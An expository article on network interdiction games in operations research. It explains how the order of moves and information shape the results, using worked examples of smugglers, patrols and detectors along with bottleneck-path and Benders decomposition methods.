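# Sequential and simultaneous moves in network interdiction games

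## The two players, the network and what each knows

A network interdiction game is a mathematical model of a contest over a network of roads, rivers, railways or pipes. One player, the operator, tries to cross the network unseen or move goods through it. The other, the interdictor, tries to detect or stop the operator with limited means, such as a single patrol or a handful of detectors. The subject belongs to operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, and uses game theory because each player needs some idea of what the other will do to choose well.

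Much depends on what each player knows about the other's choice. Police who see which road a smuggler took can go to that road, and a smuggler who sees the roadblock can drive around it. If neither sees the other's choice, both have to guess.

### Operator, interdictor, arcs and paths

*Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (Washburn and Wood, 1995) draws on the efforts of U.S. and allied forces to intercept drugs and precursor chemicals moving along river, road and air routes in Latin America and the Caribbean. The model simplifies this to one evader, who must get from one point of a network to another, and one interdictor, who can set up one inspection point.

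An arc is one directed link of the network, such as the road from one town to the next. A path is a chain of arcs from the start to the destination. Each arc has a detection probability p, the chance that the interdictor catches the operator if the operator uses the arc while the interdictor is inspecting it. If p = 1/2, a truck that drives into a checkpoint gets through half the time. The operator passes freely along arcs without an inspection, and inspecting an arc that the operator avoids has no effect. Both players know the network and all the detection probabilities.

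The names of the players vary between papers and are sometimes swapped. The operator may be called an evader, smuggler, flow player, planner or defender. *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games* (Dahan, Amin and Jaillet, 2018) offers two settings for the same model. In one, a company pumps oil or gas through pipelines while an attacker targets the pipes. In the other, criminals carry illegal goods through a transport network while a security agency sends out teams to intercept them. The interdictor is therefore the attacker in the first setting and the security agency in the second. In *MLN-EIGS* (2026), which models police units hunting someone who is trying to leave a city's road network, the interdictor is called the "defender" and the person fleeing is called the "attacker". The mathematics doesn't depend on which player is acting lawfully,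 but readers who rely on the labels will eventually confuse the roles.

The two players can also compete over travel cost rather than detection, as in *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (2026). In that paper, the interdictor adds delays to a limited number of arcs, and the evader then looks for the path with the lowest travel cost. In other models, the players compete over the quantity of goods that arrives.

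### Three routes and one inspection

A network with three parallel routes is enough to show how the games differ. Routes A, B and C each consist of a single arc from the start to the destination. The detection probabilities are 1 on A, 1/2 on B and 1/4 on C, and the interdictor has one inspection. A could be a bridge where no vehicle can hide, B an ordinary road, and C a forest track where a patrol misses three trucks in four.

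Each player has three choices, so a 3-by-3 table holds every possible outcome. Game theorists call such a table a payoff matrix. The entries are the probabilities that the interdictor detects the operator:

| | Interdictor inspects A | Interdictor inspects B | Interdictor inspects C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator takes A** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Operator takes B** | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Operator takes C** | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

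The operator picks a row to minimize the matrix entry, and the interdictor picks a column to maximize it. The off-diagonal entries are zero because the routes share no arcs, so inspecting one route does not affect traffic on another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* has a similar example, in which a fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges while a hunter waits at one of them. The hunter never misses. One bridge is safe, one has falling rocks and one has cobras. The roads in the three-route network are harmless and differ only in how well an inspection works.

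Real networks don't fit into tables like this. Take 21 towns in a row, each joined to the next by two roads. This network has only 40 arcs, but the operator chooses between two roads 20 times, so there are 2 to the power of 20, or 1,048,576, paths, and the matrix would need a row for each. Washburn and Wood point out that their game might require listing an exponential number of paths, and then show how to avoid listing them.

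### Strategies, replies and equilibrium

A pure strategy is one definite choice, such as "take route B". A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, such as taking route B with probability 1/3 and route C with probability 2/3. Dahan and colleagues describe a mixed strategy for the interdictor as a randomised dispatch of patrols.

When players randomise, the payoff is an average. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defines it as the expectation over the pure strategies that might come up. Write x for the operator's probabilities on the three routes and y for the interdictor's. The detection probability in the three-route network is then

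$$x_A y_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\,x_B y_B + \tfrac{1}{4}\,x_C y_C .$$

If both players choose among the three routes at random with equal probability, this comes to (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/9 = 7/36, a little under one in five.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the best result available against a particular strategy of the other. If the operator chooses each route with equal probability, an inspection succeeds with probability 1/3 at A, 1/6 at B and 1/12 at C, so the interdictor's best response is to inspect A every time. If the interdictor chooses each route with equal probability, the operator faces the same three probabilities, so its best response is C, where an inspection is least likely to succeed. Neither player would therefore keep choosing evenly after learning that the other was doing so.

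In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. The three-route game is zero-sum if the interdictor cares only about raising the detection probability and the operator only about lowering it. This assumption is restrictive because inspections and detours cost money, and once each side counts its own costs, the gains and losses no longer have to cancel.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, meaning that neither player gains by deviating alone. Suppose the operator takes one of two roads and the interdictor patrols one, with certain detection if they choose the same road. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the operator wants to switch if the patrol is on the same road, and the interdictor wants to switch if it isn't. But if both players choose by tossing a fair coin, the interdictor catches the operator half the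 time, and neither can change that probability while the other keeps tossing. The pair of coin tosses is therefore the equilibrium, and 1/2 is the value of the game, the expected result that each side can guarantee when it may randomise. Zero-sum games can have several equilibria, but Nash notes that in the two-person case they all give the players the same expected result, so the value is a single number.

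### Flows and cuts

The study of network interdiction developed alongside two ideas from network theory, maximum flow and minimum cut, and uses both. Suppose every arc has a capacity, a limit on how much can pass along it in a day. The maximum flow is the most that can travel from start to destination in a day without exceeding any arc's capacity. A cut is a set of arcs whose removal separates the start from the destination, and the minimum cut is the one with the least total capacity. The maximum flow always equals the capacity of the minimum cut, because everything that reaches the destination must pass through the cut, and the cut can be filled completely.

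The classic example of a maximum flow problem is also an interdiction problem. *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (Schrijver, 2012) describes a secret report that T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross wrote for the US Air Force in 1955 on the railways of the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Their model had 44 nodes and 105 links. They found a flow of 163,000 tons from Soviet sources to the satellite countries and a cut with the same capacity, which they marked on the map as "The bottleneck". According to Schrijver, they were looking for the cut because they wanted to know where air power could stop the trains, although textbooks usually introduce maximum flow as a problem of shipping as much as possible.

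In the three-route network, the only cut, or set of arcs that separates the start from the destination, consists of all three routes. If each route could carry ten trucks a day, the maximum flow and the minimum cut would both be 30 trucks a day. One inspection can't cover all three arcs, so the interdictor has to guess which one to inspect. Washburn and Wood's method for solving their game also uses flows and cuts.

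### What "first" and "second" mean

In a sequential game, or Stackelberg game, the leader chooses first and the follower replies. A police force that puts up a roadblock in plain view is a leader, and the driver who sees it and turns off is a follower. In a simultaneous game, which some papers call a Cournot game, each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. The names Stackelberg and Cournot come from economics. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) describes the standard example, in which two firms compete by deciding how much to produce. The competition is Stackelberg if one firm can commit to a quantity before the other decides, and Cournot if both decide at the same time.

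"First", "second" and "simultaneous" describe what players know about each other's choices, and most of the confusion in the subject comes from reading them as words about time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two businesses planning marketing campaigns. One settles on its plan months before the other, but neither knows what the other has chosen, so the game is simultaneous. *A course in game theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994) defines decisions as simultaneous if no player, when choosing a plan, has information about anyone else's plan.

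A player who moves second without seeing the first move is playing a simultaneous game. For example, a smuggler picks route C on Monday and sets off at dawn on Tuesday, and the patrol commander picks a road at noon on Tuesday. If no report has reached the commander, the commander has the same three options, with the same consequences, as if both had chosen on Monday. If an informer telephones at eleven on Tuesday with the name of the route, the game becomes sequential even though the timing of the moves is unchanged, because the commander can now respond to the smuggler's choice.

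Counting strategies shows the difference. Nehme (2009), in *Two-Person Games for Stochastic Network Interdiction*, quotes a definition of a strategy as a rule so complete that someone else could follow it in the player's absence. For a commander with no news of the smuggler's route, such a rule names one road to inspect, so there are three possible strategies. A commander who will learn the route needs a rule that names an inspection for each route the smuggler might take, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. One of the 27 is "inspect whichever road the truck is on", which a commander without news cannot carry out, however late the inspection takes place.

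According to Conitzer, a player is a leader in this sense only if they cannot back out of their commitment and the follower sees it before moving. The smuggler on the road at dawn, who cannot turn round, may well meet the first condition, but is not a leader unless the police see the chosen route before they move. Announcing a route without committing to it is not enough either, since a smuggler who says "I'll take B" can still take C, and the police know it.

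### The versions of the game

With the network, the stakes and the single inspection held fixed, changing what the players know gives four games.

| Version | Who commits | What the other player knows when choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Observed path | The operator | The path the operator has taken |
| Observed inspection | The interdictor | The arc under inspection |
| Simultaneous | Neither, in any way that matters | Nothing about the other's choice |
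| Announced distribution | Either one | The leader's probabilities, but not the choice drawn from them |

In most of the literature, the interdictor moves first and the evader sees the result. *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders* (2009) describes this as the standard formulation: the interdictor removes a limited number of links and the evader finds the shortest path through what is left. This suits damage that nobody can hide, such as bombed bridges, but it suits hidden patrols much less well. The same paper objects that most such models assume the evader knows everywhere the interdictor has acted. Nehme's problem shows how that assumption affects the order of play. An agency installs radiation detectors at border crossings to catch a smuggler of nuclear material. The agency is a leader if the smuggler knows where all the detectors are, and the game is simultaneous if the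 smuggler knows nothing about their locations. Nehme also treats a mixture in which only some detectors are visible.

Washburn and Wood (1995) analysed the simultaneous version, in which each side acts without knowing what the other has done. In *Continuous Network Interdiction*, Washburn (2006) notes that the interdictor usually moves first in interdiction models and cites the 1995 paper for the simultaneous case. Dahan and colleagues also describe the 1995 game as simultaneous.

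Observed paths turn up more often in models of pursuit. *GraphChase* (2025), a software platform for chases on city streets, lets users choose whether the pursuer can track the evader, the evader can track the pursuer, both can, or neither can. The case in which both can has no counterpart in the table above, because when each side makes only one choice, they can't both choose after seeing the other's. Mutual tracking makes sense only in a chase with many moves.

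Announced distributions need the most care because they closely resemble open commitments. Suppose the police publish a roster that puts the patrol at A on half of all days, at B on a third, and at C on the rest. The smuggler can study the roster but doesn't know where the patrol is today. In *MLN-EIGS*, the police likewise commit to a mixed strategy before the fugitive picks an escape route. Conitzer warns against confusing this structure with one in which the leader tosses a coin and then acts in full view. In that case the follower sees how the coin landed, so the leader gains nothing by randomising.

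Planners can't always tell which of these games they are in. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) studies a "leader's dilemma" of this kind, where the defender must choose a strategy without knowing whether the attacker will observe it.

### Why an informed second mover never does worse

On any network, a player in a zero-sum game does at least as well by moving second, after seeing the opponent's choice, as by moving first and having the opponent see their choice.

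Let f(x, y) be the detection probability when the operator chooses x and the interdictor chooses y. If the interdictor sees the operator's choice before moving, it will answer each x with the y that maximizes f, so the operator picks the x that makes this maximum smallest. The resulting detection probability is the min-max. If the operator sees the interdictor's choice before moving, it will answer each y with the x that minimizes f, so the interdictor picks the y that makes this minimum largest. The resulting probability is the max-min. The min-max is at least as large as the max-min, so each player does at least as well moving second as moving first.

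Let x₁ be the operator's best choice as leader and y₂ the interdictor's best choice as leader. Then

$$\min_x \max_y f(x,y) \;=\; \max_y f(x_1,y) \;\ge\; f(x_1,y_2) \;\ge\; \min_x f(x,y_2) \;=\; \max_y \min_x f(x,y).$$

The equalities hold by the choice of x₁ and y₂. The inequalities hold because the largest detection probability against x₁ is at least the one that y₂ produces against x₁, which is at least the smallest that the operator could achieve against y₂. Nehme gives the same proof.

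The example of two roads with certain detection shows how large the gap can be. If the interdictor sees which road the operator chose, it always catches the operator, so the min-max is 1. If the operator sees where the patrol is, it always escapes, so the max-min is 0. When neither saw the other's choice and each tossed a coin, the probability of detection was 1/2.

The simultaneous value of 1/2 lies between the other two because a follower can always ignore what it has seen. An interdictor who watches the operator set off can still inspect at random, as it would in the simultaneous game, and so secure at least the value of that game whichever path the operator has taken. An operator who has seen the patrol can likewise ignore it and hold the detection probability to that value or lower. The simultaneous value can therefore never exceed the observed-path result or fall below the observed-inspection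 result.

The proof relies on the zero-sum assumption because it uses a single number f that one player wants high and the other wants low. It doesn't establish whether the gap is zero. With definite choices the gap often remains, as in the two-road example, but von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that it is zero when the leader reveals only probabilities.

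## The operator commits to a path and the interdictor sees it

In the observed-path game, the operator commits to a path, and the interdictor sees it before choosing an arc to inspect. Dahan and Amin (2015), in *Network Flow Routing under Strategic Link Disruptions*, describe this game but attribute it to Washburn and Wood's *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, which treats the simultaneous version. The observed-path game is still worth solving, because some operators can't hide their route, and the solution is simple.

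### The worst arc decides

An interdictor who knows the path will inspect the arc on it with the highest detection probability. No other arc on the path gives a better chance, and inspecting an arc off the path catches nobody. The operator can work this out in advance, so it judges each path by its worst arc and picks the path whose worst arc is least bad. If P stands for a path and a for an arc on it, the resulting detection probability is

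$$b=\min_{P}\,\max_{a\in P}\,p_a .$$

In the three-route network, the operator compares 1, 1/2 and 1/4 and takes C, and the interdictor catches it with probability 1/4.

Longer paths make the choice less obvious. Suppose a smuggler drives from a port to a city and can pass through two towns, X and Y. The detection probability is 0.2 on the road from the port to X, 0.6 from the port to Y, 0.4 from X to Y, 0.5 from X to the city and 0.4 from Y to the city.

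| Path | Detection probabilities along it | Worst arc |
|---|---|---|
| Port, X, city | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Port, Y, city | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Port, X, Y, city | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 |

The smuggler should take the longest path. It has two roads at 0.4, but the interdictor can inspect only one of them. A detour along a hundred roads at 0.4 would be just as safe.

### Finding the path

The operator can find the best path without listing them all. It can choose a threshold, delete every arc whose detection probability is above it, and test whether any path still joins the start to the destination. If one does, the operator can hold the detection probability to the threshold or lower. The test uses a breadth-first search, which marks the start, then every town one arc away, then every town one arc from those, until it reaches the destination or has no more towns to mark.

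In the port example, a threshold of 0.4 deletes the roads from the port to Y and from X to the city but leaves the path through both towns. A threshold of 0.2 leaves only the road from the port to X, which doesn't reach the city. No road has a detection probability between 0.2 and 0.4, so b is 0.4.

Turner (2011), in *Variants of the Shortest Path Problem*, calls this the bottleneck shortest path problem and describes a version that halves the list of candidate thresholds with each test. A network with m arcs then needs about log₂ m tests, so six tests are enough for the row of 21 towns joined by 40 arcs.

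The same search shows why the operator can't do better than b. Deleting every arc with a detection probability of b or more disconnects the start from the destination, since otherwise some path would have only arcs below b. Every path therefore includes at least one of the deleted arcs, which an interdictor who sees the path can inspect.

### What being seen costs

Randomising doesn't help an operator whose path the interdictor sees, because the overall detection probability is an average of the worst-arc values of the paths the operator might take. None of these values is below b, so the average can't be either. Choosing evenly among the three routes gives a detection probability of (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 = 7/12, compared with 1/4 for always taking C.

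If the operator can hide its path, randomising becomes useful, and in the three-route network it lowers the detection probability to 1/7. But hiding the path helps only if the operator also chooses it unpredictably. The interdictor knows the network and can work out that C is the safest route when the path is visible. If the operator secretly takes C every day, the interdictor can inspect C every day and still catch it a quarter of the time.

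Hohzaki and Tanaka (2017), in *Effects of a Player's Awareness of Information Acquisition and Ability to Change*, explain the general principle that an opponent can benefit from seeing a player's choice only if the player's best strategy is mixed. The opponent already expects a pure strategy, but seeing the actual choice from a mixed one removes some of the uncertainty that the mixing created.

Being seen therefore does not hurt the operator in a network where randomizing its path would not help. Suppose every path crosses one bridge with a detection probability of 0.3, and the operator can reach and leave the bridge on safer roads. Whether or not the interdictor sees the chosen path, it will inspect the bridge and catch the operator with probability 0.3.

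The operator loses the most from being seen when there are m parallel routes, all with p = 1, as in the earlier example of two roads. If the interdictor sees the path, detection is certain. If the operator hides its path and picks a route at random, the probability of detection falls to 1/m. With ten routes, being seen raises that probability from 10% to 100%.

With one inspection, no network with the same number of routes can produce a larger proportional loss. The arcs with a detection probability of b or more separate the start from the destination, and the smallest group of them that still does so has m arcs. An interdictor who cannot see the path can inspect one of these m arcs at random. Every path uses at least one of them, so the interdictor catches the operator with probability at least b/m. Seeing the path can therefore multiply the detection probability by at most m. In the three-route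 network, m is 3 and the actual factor is 7/4.

Hohzaki and Tanaka measured the loss in a related game, in which 12 attackers cross a network as a group and 12 defenders wait on its arcs. The attackers are the operator here. Each defender on the attackers' path eliminates between 0.3 and 1 attackers, depending on the arc. In one version the defenders learn the path when the attackers are partway along it. They then put everyone they have left on the remaining arc where a defender eliminates the most attackers, which is the counterpart of inspecting the worst arc. Hohzaki and Tanaka solved ten games on each of four networks and averaged the number of attackers who got through:

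| Network | Path hidden | Path seen, attackers expect it | Path seen, attackers don't expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (7 nodes) | 7.3 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| 2 (7 nodes, more arcs) | 9.2 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| 3 (10 nodes) | 9.2 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 (10 nodes, more arcs) | 10.0 | 6.4 | 3.4 |

Being seen reduced the number of surviving attackers by between 2.4 and 3.5 if they had planned for it, and by between 3.7 and 6.6 if they hadn't. Letting them change course when they were discovered added less than 0.2 survivors on average, because the defenders could anticipate the new path too. These figures probably understate the losses from being seen from the start, since some defenders had to take positions before they knew the path.

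Expecting to be seen also helps the operator in the three-route network. An operator who wrongly believes that its path is hidden will take A, B and C with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, the best mixture for that case. An interdictor who sees every trip will then catch the operator with probability 3/7. An operator who expects to be seen will take C, which keeps the probability at 1/4.

### Several inspections

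Now suppose the interdictor has k inspections, each on a different arc, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others. To escape, the operator must get past all of them, so its chance of escape is the product of the values 1 − p on the inspected arcs of its path. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Give each arc the weight

$$w_a=-\ln(1-p_a),$$

which is 0 when p is 0 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. If the weights of the inspected arcs on the path add up to W, the operator escapes with probability $e^{-W}$. An interdictor who sees the path inspects the k arcs with the largest weights, or all of them if the path has fewer than k. The operator therefore wants the path on which the sum of the k largest weights is smallest.

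The weights are finite only if every p is below 1. If some arcs have p = 1, the operator should delete them first. If no path remains, the interdictor is certain to catch the operator.

A second inspection changes the smuggler's choice in the port example. The probability of detection is now 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64 on the path through both towns and 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60 on the path through X alone, so the smuggler switches to X alone. The worst road on that path is riskier than the worst road on the other (0.5 against 0.4), but its second-worst road is much safer (0.2 against 0.4).

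An ordinary shortest-path algorithm can't minimize the sum of the k largest weights directly, because whether an arc counts depends on the other arcs in the path. The following identity gets around this. For nonnegative weights,

$$\text{sum of the }k\text{ largest}\;=\;\min_{t\ge 0}\Big[\,kt+\sum_i \max(w_i-t,\,0)\Big].$$

To see why, take any t ≥ 0. Each of the k largest weights is at most t + max(w − t, 0), so together they total at most the expression in brackets. If t equals the k-th largest weight, the two sides are equal, because each of the k largest weights contributes w − t to the sum and the others contribute nothing. If the path has fewer than k arcs, t = 0 makes them equal. Ogryczak and Tamir (2003), in *Minimizing the sum of the k largest functions in linear time*, instead prove the identity by checking the slope of a function of t on either side of the k-th largest value.

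The operator now must minimize over both paths and t, and can do so in either order. For a fixed t, kt is constant, so the operator needs to find the shortest path when each arc has length max(w − t, 0). The best t for any path is either 0 or the weight of one of its arcs, so a network with m arcs requires at most m + 1 shortest-path calculations.

For the port example with two inspections, the calculations are as follows:

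| t | 2t | Length of the shortest path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| 0.223 (p = 0.2) | 0.446 | 0.470 | 0.916 |
| 0.511 (p = 0.4) | 1.022 | 0 | 1.022 |
| 0.693 (p = 0.5) | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
| 0.916 (p = 0.6) | 1.833 | 0 | 1.833 |

The smallest total is 0.916, which the path through X alone achieves, and 1 − $e^{-0.916}$ is 0.60, as before.

Turner describes the same method, which solves one shortest-path problem for each distinct arc cost. The method adapts a more general result. Punnen and Aneja showed in *On k-sum optimization* (1996) that minimizing the sum of the k largest weights takes polynomial time whenever minimizing an associated ordinary sum does. Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

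Requiring paths to have at least k arcs makes the problem much harder. Garfinkel, Fernandez and Lowe (2006) show in *The k-Centrum Shortest Path Problem* that this version is NP-hard, so most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists for it. The inspection game allows shorter paths. If an operator facing five inspections takes a path with two arcs, the other three inspections are wasted.

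The result also depends on each inspection being on a different arc. If all k teams could inspect the same arc, each with its own independent chance of success, the interdictor would put them all on the arc that is worst for the operator. The operator would then choose the same path as against a single inspection. Inspections also may not be independent. Forged papers that get a driver through one checkpoint will probably work at the next, so a second inspection may add less than the formula predicts.

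### When the interdictor can see the path

The model fits best when the route is physically fixed or publicly known. A company can't move a pipeline from day to day, and a ferry line has to tell passengers its route. Military convoys can be similar. In Washburn's model of roadside bombs, both sides know how much traffic uses each road. Washburn considers this assumption reasonable as long as losses are small enough that other considerations determine the traffic. If losses are heavier, the choice of route should become part of the convoys' strategy.

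Surveillance can also reveal a path, but an interdictor who sees a truck doesn't necessarily know where it will go next. On the third of their networks, Hohzaki and Tanaka found that attackers who expected to be seen lost only 0.3 survivors if the defenders learned their position partway, compared with 2.9 if the defenders learned their whole path. The interdictor also needs time to respond. A patrol that learns of the truck after it has passed the worst arc for the operator can only use the worst arc still ahead.

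An operator that could hide its path would do so, since secrecy can't hurt it in a zero-sum game, and most smugglers have some chance of keeping their route secret. The observed-path game is therefore probably the wrong model for a smuggler with a choice of unwatched roads. *Contested Route Planning* (2025), a paper on choosing routes against an adversary, identifies simultaneous shortest-path games as especially relevant earlier work.

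Such an operator might still use its solution out of caution. Taking C limits the detection probability to 1/4 whatever the interdictor knows, whereas the mixture that achieves 1/7 in secret leads to 3/7 if an informer reports every trip. Planning for the worst case in this way is called robust optimization. *Protection of flows under targeted attacks* (Matuschke, 2016) describes it as a game in which a decision-maker chooses first and an adversary then picks the most damaging scenario. *Robust and Distributionally Robust Shortest Path problems* (Filippi, Maggioni and Speranza, 2025) surveys work on the related problem of choosing a route when travel times are uncertain.

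An operator can also use the difference between the observed and hidden results to decide how much to spend on secrecy. If an interception costs the operator $1 million, reducing its probability from 1/4 to 1/7 is worth about $107,000 a trip. With ten parallel routes on which every inspection succeeds, secrecy would be worth $900,000 a trip.

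## The interdictor commits first and the operator sees the inspection

If the operator sees which arc the interdictor inspects, the operator takes a path that avoids it when one exists. The inspection can therefore catch the operator only on an arc that every path uses, and the interdictor's best choice among such arcs is the one with the highest detection probability. If no arc lies on every path, the detection probability is 0 whichever arc the interdictor inspects.

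The value of the game is 0 in the three-route network, because a roadblock on one route leaves two others open, and in the port example, because the smuggler can avoid any one of the five roads and still reach the city. When the operator committed first, the values were 1/4 and 0.4. The interdictor can find the unavoidable arcs by deleting each arc in turn and checking whether a path still joins the start to the destination.

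Extra inspections don't raise the detection probability until they cover a whole cut. With visible patrols on A and B, the operator drives through C unchecked. Adding a third patrol on C raises the detection probability from 0 to 1/4, because the operator must now pass a patrol and chooses C, where patrols are least likely to catch a truck.

### When a bottleneck makes the order irrelevant

Suppose the three routes begin at the far end of a shared entry arc E, on which the detection probability is 1/2. The operator has to use E, so an interdictor who commits first inspects E and catches the operator half the time. An operator who commits first takes C. The interdictor then still inspects E, because inspecting C would succeed with probability only 1/4, so the result is again 1/2. The simultaneous value lies between these two results, so it is also 1/2.

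The order of moves makes no difference here because each player has a definite choice that remains best even when the other knows it. The interdictor would still inspect E after learning that the truck is heading for C, and the operator can't avoid the patrol even knowing that it is at E.

A shared arc doesn't always have this effect. If inspections at E rarely work, the interdictor may do better on the routes beyond it:

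| Detection probability on E | Interdictor commits first | Neither sees the other | Operator commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/7 | 1/4 |
| 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The middle column follows from the operator choosing A, B and C with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, which limits the detection probability on the three routes to 1/7. The operator then faces the larger of 1/7 and the detection probability on E. The interdictor can guarantee the same probability by always inspecting E or by ignoring E and randomising over the routes. All three orders agree once the probability on E reaches 1/4. In general, they agree when an unavoidable arc is also the worst arc on some path.

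### Detours that cost something

A visible inspection can still hurt an operator who has a way round it if the detour takes time. Sanjab, Saad and Başar (2019), in *A Game of Drones*, model an interdictor who picks a place from which to attack a delivery drone, such as a hill or a tall building, and an operator who then picks the flight path. A successful attack means that the operator has to send another drone from the start. If the whole flight takes time T, the drone reaches the attack point after time f, an attack succeeds with probability p, and launching a replacement takes time t, the expected delivery time on a path through that point is

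$$T+\frac{p}{1-p}\,(f+t).$$

The fraction is the expected number of drones lost before one gets past. If a flight takes 30 minutes, p = 1/2 and a replacement takes ten minutes to launch, an attack point 20 minutes into the flight makes the expected delivery time 60 minutes, and a safe detour of 45 minutes is better. With an attack point two minutes into the flight, the expected time is 42 minutes, and the operator should fly straight through. The interdictor therefore has to consider the detour as well as the chance of a hit.

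### Spending a budget on arcs

Most work on interdictor-first games uses a more general two-level problem. The interdictor spends a budget on arcs, and the operator then makes the best use of the network that remains. In the shortest-path version, arc a has length c, interdicting it adds a delay d and costs r, and the interdictor can spend at most B. If x is 1 for an interdicted arc and 0 for any other, the interdictor's problem is

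$$\max_{x}\;\min_{P}\;\sum_{a\in P}(c_a+d_a x_a)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_a r_a x_a\le B .$$

The most-reliable-path version fits the same formula. The operator wants the best chance of getting past every inspection, so the delay on an arc becomes the weight −ln(1 − p) from the observed-path game, and c is 0 if an arc without an inspection is safe. Nehme uses this version for radiation detectors and applies it to 136 road crossings into the continental United States from Canada and Mexico. In that model, the agency knows only the probabilities of the smuggler's possible starts and destinations when it installs the detectors.

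In the maximum-flow version, the interdictor removes arcs and the operator sends as much as it can through the rest. Cormican's *Computational Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Network Interdiction Problems* (1995) gives an example with two cocaine routes to Miami, one through Nicaragua that can carry 10 kg a month and one through Jamaica and Nassau that can carry 20 kg. If the police can cut only one route, they should cut the larger, which leaves 10 kg. But if the larger route costs $3 million to cut, the smaller costs $1 million, and the police have $2 million, they can cut only the smaller, and 20 kg still arrives.

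### Removing arcs to reduce a flow

The maximum-flow version began without an adversary. Wollmer (1964), in *Removing Arcs from a Network*, looked for the n arcs whose loss would most reduce the maximum flow, and suggested using the result to see how sensitive a road system was to repairs and traffic accidents.

Wollmer's method works on networks that can be drawn on a flat map with roads meeting only at junctions. If the start is on the left of the map and the destination is on the right, a line between them from top to bottom crosses a set of roads that forms a cut. Wollmer places a point in each region between the roads and links neighbouring points across the road that divides them. Each link's length equals the capacity of the road it crosses, so the shortest route from top to bottom gives the minimum cut.

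Removing a road is then the same as crossing it for free, so the problem is to find the shortest route with n free crossings. For every point, Wollmer's algorithm keeps the shortest known distance from the top with no free crossings, with at most one, and so on up to n. It repeatedly checks whether any link can shorten these distances, either by adding the link's length or by using a free crossing and adding nothing, until no distance changes.

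This efficient method works only if every arc takes the same amount of resources to remove. According to Cormican, Wood showed in 1993 that the problem is NP-complete, and therefore NP-hard, on planar networks if the amounts vary, and on general networks even if every arc takes one unit.

Unequal costs make the interdictor's problem hard even when the routes are parallel. If fifty routes have different capacities and costs, the interdictor has to choose the set that removes the most capacity within the budget. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. For general networks, Wood's proof of NP-hardness used the clique problem, which is like finding a group of people in a large crowd who all know one another.

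Shortest-path interdiction is also NP-hard. *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* (2026) notes that it stays so even if the interdictor can never cut the operator off completely within its budget. The difficulty comes from large budgets. With a small fixed number of interdictions, the interdictor can try every combination. There are only 9,880 ways to choose three arcs out of 40, but more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 out of 200.

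The problem's difficulty also depends on the interdictor's choices being all-or-nothing. It becomes easy if the interdictor can spread any amount of delay over the arcs at a proportional cost. Fulkerson and Harding solved that version in 1977 with a maximum-flow method, as *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction* (2026) recounts.

### Alternating between the interdictor and the operator

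The two levels can be merged into one. Each town gets a label, with 0 for the start. If a road runs from one town to another, the second town's label can exceed the first's by at most the road's length, including any delay. The destination's highest possible label is then the shortest travel time. This turns the operator's minimization into a maximization, so the interdictor can choose the delays and the labels together in a single mixed-integer program, a problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

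In *Shortest-Path Network Interdiction*, Israeli and Wood (2002) solved this program directly, then developed decomposition methods that were orders of magnitude faster. These methods build on Benders decomposition, which splits a hard problem into a master problem and an easier subproblem. Here the master problem is to find the best delays against a short list of the operator's paths. The subproblem is to find the operator's shortest path given those delays, and that path then joins the list.

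The master problem is

$$\max_{x,\,z}\; z\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad z\le\sum_{a\in P}(c_a+d_a x_a)\ \text{ for every path } P \text{ on the list},$$

together with the budget limit. Its answer is an upper bound on what the interdictor can achieve, because the operator may have better paths that aren't on the list. The operator's reply gives a lower bound, because the interdictor can certainly achieve that travel time by using those delays. When the two bounds meet, the interdictor has an optimal plan.

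In the port example, travel takes two hours from the port to X, four from the port to Y, one from X to Y, five from X to the city and three from Y to the city. The interdictor can add four hours to the travel time on each of two roads.

| Round | Roads delayed | Upper bound (hours) | Operator's reply | Best lower bound (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None yet | Port, X, Y, city: 6 hours | 6 |
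| 2 | Port to X, X to Y | 14 | Port, Y, city: 7 hours | 7 |
| 3 | X to Y, Y to city | 11 | Port, X, city: 7 hours | 7 |
| 4 | Port to X, Y to city | 11 | Port, X, city: 11 hours | 11 |

In round 2, the list contains only the path through both towns, so delaying any two of its roads appears to yield 14 hours. The operator replies with the path through Y only. In round 3, the interdictor takes account of that path but leaves open the path through X only. By round 4, all three paths are on the list, and the bounds meet at 11 hours.

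This network is so small that the list ends up including every path. On a larger network, the method can often stop after listing a tiny fraction of its paths. The operator's problem stays easy to solve, but the master problem has integer variables and can become slow to solve as the list grows.

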